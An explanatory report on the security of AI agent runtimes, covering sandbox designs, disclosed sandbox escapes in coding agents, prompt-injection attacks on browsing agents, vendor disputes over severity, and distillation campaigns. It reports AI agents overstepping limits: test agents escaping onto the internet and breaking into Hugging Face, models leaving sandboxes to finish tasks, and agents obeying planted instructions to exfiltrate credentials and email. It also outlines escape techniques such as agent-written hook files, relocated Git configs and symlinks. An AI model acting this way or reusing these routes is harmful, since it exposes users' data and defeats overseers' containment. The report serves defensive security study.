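# Sandbox escapes by AI agents and distillation of AI models: the public evidence on the security of agent runtimes

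## What an agent runtime, a sandbox and distillation are

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a web browser or an API (an interface that lets one program use another). The model itself only produces text. The agent runtime is the system around the model that lets it act. It includes the program that runs the model, the agent's tools, credentials, network access and logs, and usually a sandbox. A sandbox is an environment meant to limit which files, programs and networks the agent can reach.

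Two kinds of problems have arisen around agent runtimes. Agents have acted outside their sandboxes. In July 2026, for example, agents that OpenAI was testing reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. AI developers also accuse rival firms of collecting their models' outputs in bulk to train competing models, a form of distillation.

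### One coding task

Codex is OpenAI's coding agent. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows a request to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the text file that introduces a piece of software. The Codex program on the user's machine assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools the model may call, a description of the sandbox's file and network permissions, the current folder and the user's request. It sends the prompt to the provider's API. The reply is either a closing message to the user or a request for a tool call, in this case a command that displays the README. The program runs the command, adds the result to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. This repeats until the model stops requesting tool calls and reports that it has added the diagram. One user request can take hundreds of rounds.

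The model only outputs text, and the runtime determines what actions follow. Security therefore depends heavily on fairly ordinary code, as *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out. The paper collects 446 published security advisories about the source code of OpenClaw, an agent that people install on their own computers. Such a runtime has components that build the prompt, parse the reply, pick the tool, write to memory, open connections and check permissions. In a local agent of this type, they all run with the user's full rights, and no internal isolation contains a fault in any one of them. For example, a permission check may run after the action it was meant to stop, or the component that picks the tool may look up a file path outside the sandbox, even if the sandbox itself is sound.

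Two controls can apply before an agent runs a command. The sandbox sets technical limits, and an approval policy determines when the agent has to stop and ask a person. OpenAI's *Sandbox*, the documentation for Codex, distinguishes the two. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users of the coding agent Claude Code approved roughly 93% of permission prompts, and paid less attention to each as the prompts accumulated. Anthropic then added a sandbox within which the agent could mostly work without asking, and the number of prompts fell by 84%. This is a sensible trade, but the sandbox now has to provide the protection that human approval nominally provided before.

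### Processes and files

The command runs as a process on a computer, and methods of isolating that process vary in strength. The weakest relies on restrictions built into the operating system, as Claude Code does on a developer's laptop.

A container gives a group of processes its own view of files and the network but shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system. In the claude.ai chat product, for example, Claude runs code in a container whose files last only for the session. A virtual machine runs its own kernel. The first version of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, ran in a virtual machine and could access only a settings folder and the folder the user had picked.

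The choice between sandboxes depends on how each one handles the kernel. Containers share a kernel, so a kernel bug in one is a bug in all of them (Ghosh, 2026). *Tracekit Box*, the paper that makes this point, describes an open-source sandbox that gives every job its own small virtual machine. gVisor, the software around claude.ai's containers, is an intermediate option. It intercepts a program's requests to the kernel and handles them in a substitute, which makes the program somewhat slower.

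Virtual machines have drawbacks too. When Cowork's failed to start, the whole product froze because the agent loop ran inside it, so Anthropic moved the loop out and left only code execution inside. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a similar setup for its model tests in *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, where the controlling program runs outside the sandbox and sends commands in. Cowork's corporate customers also found that their security-monitoring software could no longer track what the agent was doing, because the virtual machine isolated the agent from that software too.

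A sandbox may not cover everything an agent runs. Codex's sandbox applies to its own shell tool, but tools that a user connects from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits, as Bolin notes. If Claude Code's sandbox cannot start, for example because a component is missing, the program by default shows a warning and runs the commands without it, according to Anthropic's documentation. An administrator can configure the program to stop instead.

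Sandboxes commonly let an agent write files only inside the project folder. The agent can still affect the rest of the computer, because programs outside the sandbox read that folder. A developer's editor, its extensions and various background services treat the project's configuration files as instructions for how to build, test or launch things. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reports flaws that the security firm Pillar found in four coding agents. In almost every case, the agent did not need to break the sandbox. It wrote a file, or otherwise left something, that a trusted program outside later ran or treated as safe.

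### Network and credentials

An egress allowlist is the list of outside destinations that a sandbox may contact. Codex's cloud version offers a ready-made list of sites from which programmers commonly download software. Default internet access varies between products. Codex's cloud tasks have none after setup unless the user turns it on, according to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, while Cursor's cloud coding agents have it by default. Allowlists can be long. The one in the test environment of *Permission Denied* (2026), a study of coding agents under strict security settings, contains 205 domains.

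A sandbox needs both file limits and network limits. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) argues that an agent with open network access can send out any secret file it can read, and that an agent with unrestricted file access can find a way to loosen the network limits.

Even with both in place, an allowlist usually checks only where a request is going, not what it does there. Claude Cowork's allowlist included Anthropic's own API because the agent needed to reach it. An outside researcher showed that a planted file could get the agent to upload the user's documents through that API to someone else's Anthropic account. "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated," Anthropic wrote. The fix was a filter that passes only requests carrying the session's own token. Anthropic now suggests treating each allowlist entry as granting access to everything the destination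 can do.

A package proxy raises the same problem more acutely. This internal service fetches and stores software packages so that sandboxes need no direct internet access. An agent that needs a testing library, for example, asks the proxy, which gets it from the public registry. OpenAI gave its sandboxes access to one such proxy, Artifactory, for tasks in which it had cut off the internet. But the proxy itself must be online. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) gives the general rule that a workload able to take over an allowlisted destination can reach whatever that destination can reach. The agents in the July incident got out this way, through a flaw in Artifactory that OpenAI (2026) describes as a zero-day, meaning that Artifactory's maker did not know of the flaw when the agents first exploited it.

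Credentials are the passwords and keys that software uses to prove its identity. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* assumes that code written by an agent can read any credential in its environment, including one just retrieved from a secure store. The remedy is to keep the real key outside the environment and have a broker add it to approved outgoing requests. Claude Code's web version does this for access to code repositories. The sandbox holds a limited credential, and a proxy outside it attaches the real one after checking, among other things, that the agent is sending its changes to the right branch.

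### Prompt injection

These restrictions matter partly because the model can't be trusted to do only what its user wants. One reason is prompt injection, in which someone places text in material an agent reads so that the agent will follow it as an instruction. In an example from OpenAI, a user asks Codex to fix a reported bug, and the bug report contains an instruction to run a script that sends project data to a stranger's server.

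Training helps models resist such attacks. Anthropic reports that on one benchmark, single attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time, rising to 5 or 6% when attackers could adapt over 100 attempts. Claude did far worse in an internal exercise in February 2026, where the malicious text came through the user. A researcher tricked an employee into pasting in a prompt that looked routine but contained a request to send out cloud credentials, and Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. The model had no sign of an attack, because the request came from its own user. Limits on file and network access would have stopped the attack even though the model complied.

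An agent can also act outside its intended limits when no attacker is involved. Anthropic has seen its models "helpfully" leave a sandbox to finish a task. This report therefore uses "sandbox escape" for any case in which an agent's actions take effect outside those limits, whether or not the isolation software broke.

### The provider's API, and distillation

The last boundary is the provider's API. Unlike the others, it is meant to let things out. A commercial model usually stays on the provider's servers and its outputs go to the customer through the API, though the provider can withhold some of them. In the Codex session above, the user's machine receives a summary of the model's reasoning and an encrypted full version that only the server can read. Tool calls must arrive unencrypted so that the runtime can carry them out. A customer who runs an agent therefore has a trace, a record of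 the session that contains the messages, tool calls, results and any visible reasoning.

Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another. The developer puts a large number of questions or tasks to a "teacher" model, keeps the answers, and trains a "student" model to produce answers like them. It is a normal part of the trade. A lab with a large model that is expensive to run may have it answer a hundred thousand customer-service questions, then train a small model of its own on the results and offer that one at a fraction of the price. Nobody has been wronged. (A lab that owns both models can also train the student on the probabilities the teacher gave to each possible next word, whereas an outsider mostly has to make do with the text.)

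A distillation campaign is the organised collection of a provider's model outputs to train another model, allegedly in breach of the provider's terms of use. The training may be the same as in lawful distillation, but the two differ in who owns the teacher model and what the owner has agreed to.

In an escape, an agent's actions cross a boundary they should not cross, while in a distillation campaign, outputs leave through a channel that the provider opened on purpose and someone puts them to a forbidden use. After an escape, an engineer can generally find the gap and close it, but a campaign may involve no gap. A programming question asked to train a rival model can be word for word the question that a paying programmer asks, so the provider has to guess at the purpose from the volume and pattern of requests and from who seems to be behind them. The distinction isn't absolute, since the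 Cowork upload also went through a permitted channel and the eventual fix had to look at whose request it was. But there the agent was acting against its own user's interests, whereas in a campaign the customer gets what they asked for.

### How far each kind of evidence reaches

Much of the public evidence on both problems comes from parties with a stake in them, such as AI developers, security vendors and governments. It takes several forms, which support quite different conclusions.

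A proof of concept shows that an attack is possible but doesn't establish how likely it is. Pillar's researchers reproduced every escape they reported, so the flaws were real. Google accepted the two findings about its agent Antigravity as valid but downgraded them as difficult to exploit, since the user would first have to fall for a trick or trust a poisoned project.

A controlled test measures how often models escape under conditions the testers set. In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) put models in containers with known weaknesses, told them to get out, and left monitoring switched off. Each container sat inside a virtual machine, so a model that escaped the container was still confined. On tasks of medium difficulty, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of runs (95% confidence interval 26% to 56%).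 These results measure the models' ability to escape; the test did not measure how likely an agent is to leave a well-built sandbox during normal work. Such figures also go out of date quickly. Within two months of publication, the same researchers had to add newer models. One of them, Claude Mythos Preview, solved nearly all of the public version of the test, though with a token budget (an allowance of text to read and write) forty times as large.

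An incident report covers one event, usually as told by the organisation it happened to. OpenAI published a technical report on the July incident, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research published a longer analysis. But OpenAI had asked the two groups to look only at the events of July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Reports can also leave out details that readers need to judge the safeguards. In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of the software vendor Coder tried to grade each layer of OpenAI's sandbox from public disclosures and mostly could not. For the isolation of the machine itself, the disclosures contained only the phrase "highly isolated" and named no mechanism.

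Accusations are the hardest evidence to weigh, and they make up most of the public record on distillation campaigns. The accuser chooses what to disclose. The provider has the logs of who asked its model what, the accused firm knows what went into its training data, and outsiders ordinarily see neither. Even proof that a firm collected millions of outputs would not establish whether it trained on them or how much they helped. Researchers can estimate how much outputs help by distilling models themselves and measuring what the student gains, but the results apply to the models and amounts of data they used, and such experiments cannot establish what a particular company did.

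## Flaws that researchers found in coding agents' sandboxes

The seven flaws that Pillar reported on July 20, 2026 affect agents that run on a developer's own computer, which also holds source code, passwords and access keys. Cursor and Google's Antigravity are code editors with a built-in agent. OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI run in a terminal. Cohen and colleagues trace the failures to four causes: sandboxes that permit anything not explicitly forbidden, project settings that act as code, commands that a product treats as safe based only on their names, and powerful background programs that run outside the sandbox.

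### From a README to a command outside the sandbox

Cursor's sandbox lets the agent work freely inside the project folder, but Cursor should ask the user before the agent runs anything on the rest of the machine. Suppose a developer asks the agent to set up a new project, and someone has planted an instruction in the project's README. The agent follows it by writing a settings file in the project folder, which the sandbox allows, and then finishes its turn.

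Cursor has a component that automatically runs commands, called hooks, at moments like this. Developers use hooks to automate chores. The component reads them from settings files in the project, including the one the agent has just written, and runs them outside the sandbox. The planted command therefore runs with the user's full rights and without a request for approval.

Cohen (2026), in *The hook was already in the workspace*, demonstrated this with a command that opened the calculator, a common harmless stand-in for theft or sabotage. Cursor supported this type of settings file for compatibility with Claude Code. Cohen argues that developers tend to guard their own product's settings and overlook the formats they borrow. The flaw scored 8.5 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale. The US government's record of it, NVD's *CVE-2026-48124*, lists every Cursor version before 3.0.0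 as affected.

Cohen proposed that Cursor either show a separate approval prompt that names the command and the file it came from, or run hooks inside the same sandbox as the agent's own commands. The second option looks more reliable because people readily approve prompts.

### Files that other programs act on

A project file can also become a running program without a hook. Python projects often contain their own copy of the Python interpreter, and an extension that comes with Cursor looks for these copies and briefly runs each one outside the sandbox to learn its version. The agent could write to the folder that holds the copy, so it could put a different program there for the extension to run.

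Lisichkin (2026) found in *The sandbox let me edit a venv, and something else ran it* that the extension recognises a Python environment by the files in it, whatever the folder is called, so forbidding the usual folder names would not have helped. Lisichkin recommended switching off the automatic search or protecting the files. Cursor has since fixed the flaw.

Cursor's sandbox had a name-based rule to protect the configuration file of Git, the program that tracks changes to code. That file can name helper programs for Git to run, so the sandbox stopped the agent from writing to it at its usual location. But Git lets a project keep its configuration elsewhere. Cohen (2026), in *Git directories do not have to be called .git*, moved the configuration, and Cursor's Git extension, which inspects new projects automatically, ran the helper named in it. Cohen proposes that the sandbox find where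 Git actually keeps its configuration and protect that location, and that the extension ignore helpers in any project the user has not confirmed.

Antigravity had a longer list of protected settings files, but the list omitted a file that can start tasks when a project opens. Lisichkin (2026), in *A time bomb in .vscode*, used that file to get past Secure Mode, the product's strictest setting. The attack takes effect only after the user restarts the editor, so the planted text also gets the agent to ask for a restart.

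Adding the missing file to the list would stop this particular attack. Lisichkin thinks a list of the files an agent *may* write would be better, but that the editor would still automatically run settings an agent wrote. That seems right, and the problem is hard for a vendor to fix completely because the programs that read a project folder depend on what each developer has installed.

### Forbidden operations and safe commands

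On a Mac, several of these products rely on Seatbelt, Apple's built-in sandboxing engine, which applies a profile of rules to a program. Claude Code also uses it (Willison, 2026). A profile can forbid everything except what the agent needs, or permit everything except what looks dangerous. Antigravity's profile did the latter.

macOS marks files that a sandboxed program creates and refuses to launch them outside the sandbox. Lisichkin (2026), in *Escaping Antigravity's Allow-Default Seatbelt*, found an operation that Antigravity's profile did not forbid and used it to produce a program without the mark. Apple had closed a similar route in 2023, but its repair made no difference under so permissive a profile. A strict profile is more trouble to build, and Lisichkin warns that it will break things in the first week. It does at least spare the vendor from having to foresee every dangerous operation.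 Anthropic gives a reason to expect this to matter more over time: capable models are better at finding unexpected paths, often around restrictions "nobody thought to write down".

The Codex CLI flaw came from a list of commands that Codex treated as harmless and ran without approval and outside the sandbox. One was a Git command that normally just displays an earlier change to the code but can also write to a file when given particular options. Fogel (2026), in *GitPwned*, used it to alter Git's configuration so that a later, routine Git command ran a program chosen by the attacker. The sandbox and the approval prompt both exempted commands on the list, so neither could guard against a mistake in it.

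Fogel reported the flaw on January 7, 2026. OpenAI released a fix on February 4, rated the severity at 8.6 and paid a bounty. Codex now checks a Git command's options and requires approval for anything that can do more than read, according to *WS-2026-0013* (2026), an entry in the security firm Mend.io's vulnerability database. But another form of Git command still ran without approval until a release on April 30, according to Backslash Security's list of later Codex fixes.

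Fogel counts this as the second sandbox escape in Codex CLI since September 2025. In the earlier one, the program based the sandbox's limits on a working folder that the model had supplied.

Antigravity had a related flaw in its file-search tool. The tool passed the agent's search text to another program without checking it properly, so the text could contain an option that made the program run code. *Prompt Injection leads to RCE and Sandbox Escape in Antigravity* (Lisichkin, 2026) described the flaw in April, three months before the series was published. Secure Mode did not stop that attack either.

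### A background service with more access than the agent

The route out of Antigravity's sandbox didn't work on Codex CLI, Cursor and Gemini CLI because all three use strict Seatbelt profiles. Pillar instead went through Docker Desktop, a program that many developers use to run containers, whose background service has wide access to the user's files. *One Docker socket to rule them all* (Lisichkin, 2026) showed that a sandboxed agent with network access could use that service to start a container that could read and change the user's home folder. The sandbox restricted the agent's own process but not the service, which was a separate program.

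The remedy is to keep the agent from contacting such services unless the user has specifically allowed it. Cursor fixed the flaw in version 3.0.0, according to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-73218*. The Hacker News reports that this version came out on April 2, 2026, and also fixed two other sandbox flaws, called DuneSlide and rated 9.8 in severity.

### Claude Code and Claude Cowork

Pillar's series did not cover Anthropic's products, but other researchers found comparable flaws in them. Claude Code's Linux sandbox protected one project settings file from the agent, but not a second one if that file did not exist when the program started. Code inside the sandbox could create the file and add hooks that would run with the user's permissions at the next start. This is nearly the same mistake as Cursor's. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026), version 2.1.2 fixed it. Wiz's *CVE-2026-25725* lists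 two severity scores for the flaw, 10.0 under CVSS version 3.1 and 7.7 under version 4.0, so comparing scores between products requires care.

Two other flaws affected Claude Code's network limits. The program sends outgoing traffic through a filter that checks each destination against the user's allowlist. An empty allowlist should have blocked all network access, but the filter treated it as permission to connect anywhere. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* reports that Anthropic fixed this on November 26, 2025. Aonan Guan, a security researcher, then found that the filter and the operating system could interpret a specially formed address differently, so the filter could approve one destination while the computer connected to another.

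Researchers at the firm Accomplish AI escaped Claude Cowork's virtual machine on a Mac with an attack they named SharedRoot. A flaw in the virtual machine's kernel let the agent gain root (administrator rights) inside it. The agent could then reach anything the logged-in user could, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials*. The agent was therefore restricted to the folder the user had connected only as long as it did not have root in the virtual machine.

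The security firm Armadin found a way to run commands as root inside Cowork's sandbox on Windows and escape the isolation layer. It also found a second flaw that removed the network restrictions. SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026) describes an attack that starts from code already running on the Windows machine.

### Symbolic links

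A symbolic link is a file that points to another file, so a program that writes to the link changes the target. A malicious project can include a link that looks like an ordinary project file but points elsewhere on the computer. Wiz's *GhostApproval* reports that this attack worked against six assistants: Amazon Q Developer, Claude Code, Augment, Cursor, Antigravity and Windsurf. Amazon, Cursor and Google rated the flaw critical or high and fixed it, according to ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools*.

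Another attack of this type, SymJack, worked against a different set of six products, including Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and GitHub's Copilot CLI. The agent altered a different file from the one the user had approved changing. According to PointGuard AI's *Symlink Sleight of Hand Hijacks Six AI Coding Agents*, some vendors now check where a link leads before showing the approval prompt. Symbolic links have caused security problems since the early days of Unix, so vendors could have anticipated this one.

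| Product and flaw | Boundary crossed | Report and repair | Severity or vendor's verdict | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor: hook settings | Project folder to user's machine | Fixed in 3.0.0, April 2, 2026 | 8.5 | Cohen |
| Cursor: Python environment | Project folder to user's machine | Fixed; published July 20, 2026 | Vendor published an advisory | Lisichkin |
| Cursor: relocated Git configuration | Project folder to user's machine | Fixed in 3.0.0, April 2, 2026 | Accepted; CVE pending in July | Cohen and colleagues |
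| Cursor, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI: Docker service | Sandbox to user's home folder | Cursor fixed it in 3.0.0 | Cursor: high; OpenAI: informational; Gemini CLI: not a bug | Lisichkin |
| Codex CLI: "safe" Git command | Approval prompt and sandbox | Reported January 7, fixed February 4, 2026 | 8.6 | Fogel |
| Antigravity: permissive Seatbelt profile | Sandbox to user's machine | Published July 20, 2026 | Valid, downgraded | Lisichkin |
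| Antigravity: task file | Secure Mode to user's machine | Published July 20, 2026 | Valid, downgraded | Lisichkin |
| Antigravity: search tool | Secure Mode | Published April 20, 2026 | — | Lisichkin |
| Claude Code: settings file | Sandbox to user's machine | Disclosed February 6, 2026; fixed in 2.1.2 | 10.0 or 7.7, by CVSS version | Wiz |
| Claude Code: empty allowlist | Network limits | Fixed November 26, 2025 | CVE issued for a library | SecurityWeek |
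| Claude Code: misread address | Network limits | Fixed March 31, 2026; Guan's report April 3 | Duplicate report; no CVE | SecurityWeek |
| Claude Cowork on Windows | Virtual machine and network limits | Reported March 20, declined March 24, 2026 | Not a security issue | SiliconANGLE |
| Claude Cowork on Mac (SharedRoot) | Virtual machine to user's files | Closed without a direct fix | "Informative" | The Next Web |
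| Six assistants: GhostApproval | Project folder to other files | Fixed by Amazon, Cursor and Google | Critical or high at those three | ITPro |

### What counts as a vulnerability

Pillar sent its Docker finding to three vendors. Cursor treated it as high-severity. OpenAI agreed that Codex should not behave this way and paid for the report, but classed it as informational and declined to request a CVE number. The Gemini CLI team replied that its documentation already described the risk. Pillar's summary table lists the finding as fixed, but it is fixed only in Cursor.

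OpenAI's reason was that the attack depends on the user's configuration. It said that Codex's current permission system blocks connections to services like Docker's unless the user explicitly allows them. In Lisichkin's demonstration, the only extra permission was general network access. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI tightened the permissions after the test, which would make an informational rating fair for current versions. The Gemini CLI team's answer is harder to accept, because a warning in the documentation doesn't protect a user who has turned on a sandbox and assumes that it works.

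Google downgraded the Antigravity findings on the grounds that they are difficult to exploit, and this argument has some merit for the Seatbelt flaw. The attack works only when Secure Mode, which is on by default, is off and the user lets the agent run commands without approval. Lisichkin replies that people choose to skip approval once they tire of clicking "approve", and that the most exposed users are those who turned the sandbox on so that they could stop worrying. Vendors do offer sandboxes for that purpose.

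Google's reasoning is weaker for the task-file flaw, which works in Secure Mode. The flaw requires the user to open a project that contains planted text and later restart the editor, and developers routinely do both.

Anthropic declined Armadin's report because the attacker must already be able to run code on the user's machine. This is a conventional reason, since someone who can run programs on a computer can usually read the user's files directly and gains little by going through Cowork. But it does not apply to SharedRoot, which began inside the virtual machine. Oren Yomtov of Accomplish AI told The Hacker News that the team connected a folder to a fresh session, sent one short message and watched the agent read and write files all over the Mac, with "no permission prompt anywhere". Anthropic still closed that report as "informative", although it had accepted the Claude Code settings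 flaw, which also began with code inside a sandbox. It is hard to tell from outside why Anthropic treated the two cases differently.

Bugcrowd, the company that handles such reports for OpenAI, at first could not reproduce Fogel's attack on Codex because the model refused the planted instruction. Fogel argued that refusal is probabilistic, so a model may refuse nine times and comply on the tenth, and that the sandbox is meant to protect against that case. OpenAI accepted the report. The flaw in the sandbox exists whether or not the model refuses, though refusals affect how often an attack would succeed.

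Vendors also differ in how much they promise. Pillar Security's *The Agent Security Paradox* quotes Cursor's guidance that its list of permitted commands is "best-effort" and that bypasses are possible. A vendor that says this can cite its warning when someone reports a bypass, though customers may have assumed the list was a firm limit.

### Repairs without a notice

The argument over Claude Code's network filter is about what a vendor owes its users after a repair. Guan complained that Anthropic had fixed the misread-address flaw without a CVE number or a mention in the release notes. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that its own team had found the problem first. It published the change in a public code repository on March 27 and shipped it in Claude Code 2.1.88 on March 31, three days before Guan's report arrived. (Guan dates the fix to version 2.1.90.)

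Anthropic's timeline counters the suggestion that it took Guan's work without credit, but not the complaint about notice to users. Guan says the flaw had been there since the sandbox became generally available on October 20, 2025, and a company still running an old version had no easy way to learn that its network limits could fail.

The empty-allowlist flaw did get a CVE number, but it was assigned to the underlying library. GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* reproduces an advisory that describes the fault in that library and does not mention Claude Code. Guan objected that most Claude Code users don't know the library exists. Lyons (2026), in *Even Claude agrees*, reports that Guan counted two silent fixes in five months, neither with an advisory for Claude Code itself.

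Other vendors issue few CVE numbers too. *BadVibes* (2026), a set of slides from the Black Hat conference, tallies reports of command injection, a flaw in which text meant as data runs as a command. The researchers made 15 reports across Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI, Amazon's Kiro and Microsoft's Copilot in VS Code. Vendors issued two CVE numbers, both for Claude Code, so by that measure Anthropic discloses more than its competitors.

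Companies often hold software at a fixed version, and many decide what to update by checking for known CVEs, so they can miss security fixes that have no CVE. Backslash Security found a series of changes to Codex's security boundaries in the release notes for seven weeks of 2026, and a company that stayed on an older version kept the older boundary. Because vendors fix some flaws without publishing CVEs, CVE counts understate the number of flaws and make a vendor that discloses more look worse.

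### How common the flaws are, and whether attackers have used them

Broader surveys suggest that specialists can easily find such flaws. BeyondMachines' *Researchers report a vulnerability class in AI-Powered development tools dubbed IDEsaster* describes how the researcher Ari Marzouk found more than 30 flaws in AI coding tools in a six-month investigation. Vaughan's *GuardFall and ShellSieve* (2026) reports that the security firm Adversa AI tested the filters meant to block dangerous commands in 11 popular open-source agents and got past them in 10.

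Adversa's result comes closest to a rate, because Adversa applied one kind of attack to a set of products. But it concerns command filters, and a product may also have an operating-system sandbox behind its filter, which is why Vaughan recommends Codex CLI. The sandbox helps only if every command passes through it, and the Codex flaw that Fogel found was in commands that skipped it. The other counts have no denominator, and researchers choose well-known products, look where they expect flaws and publish when they succeed.

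Writing for Pillar, Karliner (2026) argues in *Our Week of Sandbox Escapes Had Seven Real World Examples* that many more flaws must exist, because people found these seven by hand over several months. That is plausible, but Pillar sells a product that monitors for such escapes. Karliner also refers to more than nine "vendor-confirmed" vulnerabilities. The series reaches nine only if the Docker finding counts once for each product, and the Gemini CLI team denied that it was a bug.

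Accomplish AI estimated that about half a million Mac users were potentially vulnerable to SharedRoot, Techzine reports. The figure covers people who used Cowork locally before an update from Anthropic and does not measure how many of them were attacked.

There is little public evidence that attackers have used these flaws. ITPro reports no evidence that anyone has exploited GhostApproval outside research. MITRE's record for the Claude Code settings flaw lists exploitation as "none", but that assessment dates from February 6, the day the flaw became public. Pillar's posts describe demonstrations but no attacks on real users.

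This silence is weaker evidence of safety than it would be for a flaw in, say, a public web server, whose operator has logs of who connected. Cohen and colleagues say that on a developer's machine, the handoff from the agent's file to the program that runs it is invisible by default. A victim might find that a key had leaked and never connect the theft to a coding agent.

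## Flaws in browsing agents and hosted sandboxes

A browsing agent reads web pages, clicks and fills in forms on its user's behalf, usually in a browser where the user is already logged in to email, shops and work accounts. Some agents are built into a browser, like those in Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, and others are extensions, like Anthropic's Claude in Chrome. Pillar's attacks on coding agents mostly had to get a file past a sandbox. An attack on a browsing agent can skip that step because the agent already has access to most of what an attacker would want.

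The same-origin policy in browsers stops a script on one page from reading data on another unless both pages have the same origin, meaning the protocol, host name and port number in their addresses. A script on a forum, for example, can't read a visitor's email in another tab. The policy doesn't restrict the user, who can copy text between tabs, or an agent acting as the user. If a forum comment contains an instruction to open the user's email and copy something out, and the agent obeys, data crosses between sites even though the browser's isolation works as designed. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the injected comment to a script that the agent runs.

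### Brave's findings on Comet

Chaikin and Sahib described an attack of this kind in *Agentic Browser Security*, published on August 20, 2025. Both work for Brave, which makes a competing browser. They hid an instruction in a Reddit comment and asked Comet to summarise the page. Comet fetched a login code from the user's Gmail and posted it, with the user's email address, in a public reply. A stranger could then use the two to take over the user's Perplexity account.

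Perplexity's Comet browser passed the page's text to the model without separating it from the user's request. Brave reported the flaw on July 25, and Perplexity released a first, incomplete fix two days later. The flaw appeared to be gone on August 13, but after publishing its report, Brave found that Perplexity still hadn't fully stopped this kind of attack. That isn't very surprising, since an attacker can phrase an instruction in endless ways.

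Two more findings followed on October 21. In Chaikin and Sahib's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Comet obeyed screenshot text that was too faint for a person to notice. Another browser, Fellou, sent a page's content to its model whenever the user asked to visit the page, so an attacker's site could redirect the agent even if the user hadn't asked for a summary.

Brave has a commercial interest here, but Perplexity acknowledged the August flaw. Besides better filtering, Brave recommends that browsers keep agentic browsing separate from ordinary browsing, arguing that an agent summarising Reddit doesn't need to open the user's email. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, found no documented sandboxing and no third-party testing for Comet.

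### SquareX and Perplexity

*Comet's MCP API Allows AI Browsers to Execute Local Commands*, published by the browser security firm SquareX on November 19, 2025, reported a different flaw in Comet. Mainstream browsers stop an extension from running programs on the computer unless the user has separately allowed it. Comet came with two built-in extensions that users could not switch off, and SquareX reported that an interface in the browser let them run any command. SquareX demonstrated this with an extension that impersonated one of the built-in ones and launched ransomware.

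Perplexity called the report "entirely false", according to TechRadar. It objected in Techplugged's *Perplexity rejects SquareX vulnerability claims in Comet browser* that the user would have to turn on developer mode and install the malicious extension by hand, and that users consent to local commands when they set up the tools that need them. SquareX answered in Help Net Security's *Security gap in Perplexity’s Comet browser exposed users to system-level attacks* that its attack had needed no such tool and no further consent. It also said that outside researchers had reproduced the attack, and that the attack worked on every copy of Comet until Perplexity silently updated the browser.

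SecurityWeek's *SquareX and Perplexity Quarrel Over Alleged Comet Browser Vulnerability* reports that Perplexity took steps to block the attack, which is hard to reconcile with its "entirely false" response. But Perplexity has a point about the attack's difficulty. Lionel Litty of the security firm Menlo Security told Security Buzz, in *Hidden API Sparks Fears Over AI Browser Security*, that the attack had to clear "a significant bar" first. SquareX's more serious concern doesn't depend on its demonstration. Perplexity's own website could trigger the interface, so someone who broke into that site might have reached every user's computer. SiliconANGLE (2025) notes that SquareX had no evidence that Perplexity was misusing the interface.

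### Five browsing agents in August 2026

The broadest set of attacks came from Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents. At the Black Hat conference on August 5, 2026, its researchers presented more than 20 flaws in browsing agents from five companies. They planted instructions in calendar invitations, emails and social media posts. SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* and SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* describe the results, and Particle News gives the dates of the repairs to Comet.

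| Agent | Demonstrated effect | Vendor's response | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comet | Took over a PC; stole passwords from a password manager | Told in October 2025; first fix failed; file access closed February 13, 2026 | SC Media, Particle News |
| ChatGPT Atlas | Sent phishing messages to all WhatsApp contacts; placed an Amazon order | Told in January 2026; OpenAI says it deployed an update | SecurityWeek |
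| Claude in Chrome | Copied an inbox, shared Google Drive files, took over Slack and X accounts | Told in December 2025 and January 2026; classed as "informative" | SecurityWeek |
| Copilot in Edge | Opened a site that ran malware in the background | Did not patch every flaw | SC Media |
| Gemini in Chrome | Deleted rented cloud servers | Patched every reported flaw and paid $1,000 | SC Media |

The Amazon order shows how a firm restriction on one agent can fail when that agent can communicate with another. OpenAI had barred Atlas from pressing the final purchase button, but Atlas asked Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, to place the order.

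SecurityWeek reported in August that the Atlas and Claude flaws remained unpatched. OpenAI said it had updated Atlas earlier in the year "to address the issue", according to The Indian Express' *Could hackers use AI agents to spam your WhatsApp contacts?*. Both accounts may be right, because an update can make these attacks harder without stopping the agent from reading one site and acting on another. OpenAI planned to retire Atlas on August 9 and said the protections also covered the browser features of its new ChatGPT app.

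The two accounts of the conference also disagree about which product did best. The Indian Express reports that Zenity found the most protections in Atlas, while SC Media judged that only Chrome did well. Google's record of fixes supports SC Media's view.

Zenity's co-founder Michael Bargury blames the vendors' decisions about what their agents can do. *PleaseFix* (Bargury, 2026) notes that Atlas acts across sites, Comet had access to local files, and Claude runs scripts on any website. "These are design choices, not vulnerabilities," he writes. This may explain Anthropic's "informative" label, but the harm to a user whose inbox a stranger has copied is the same.

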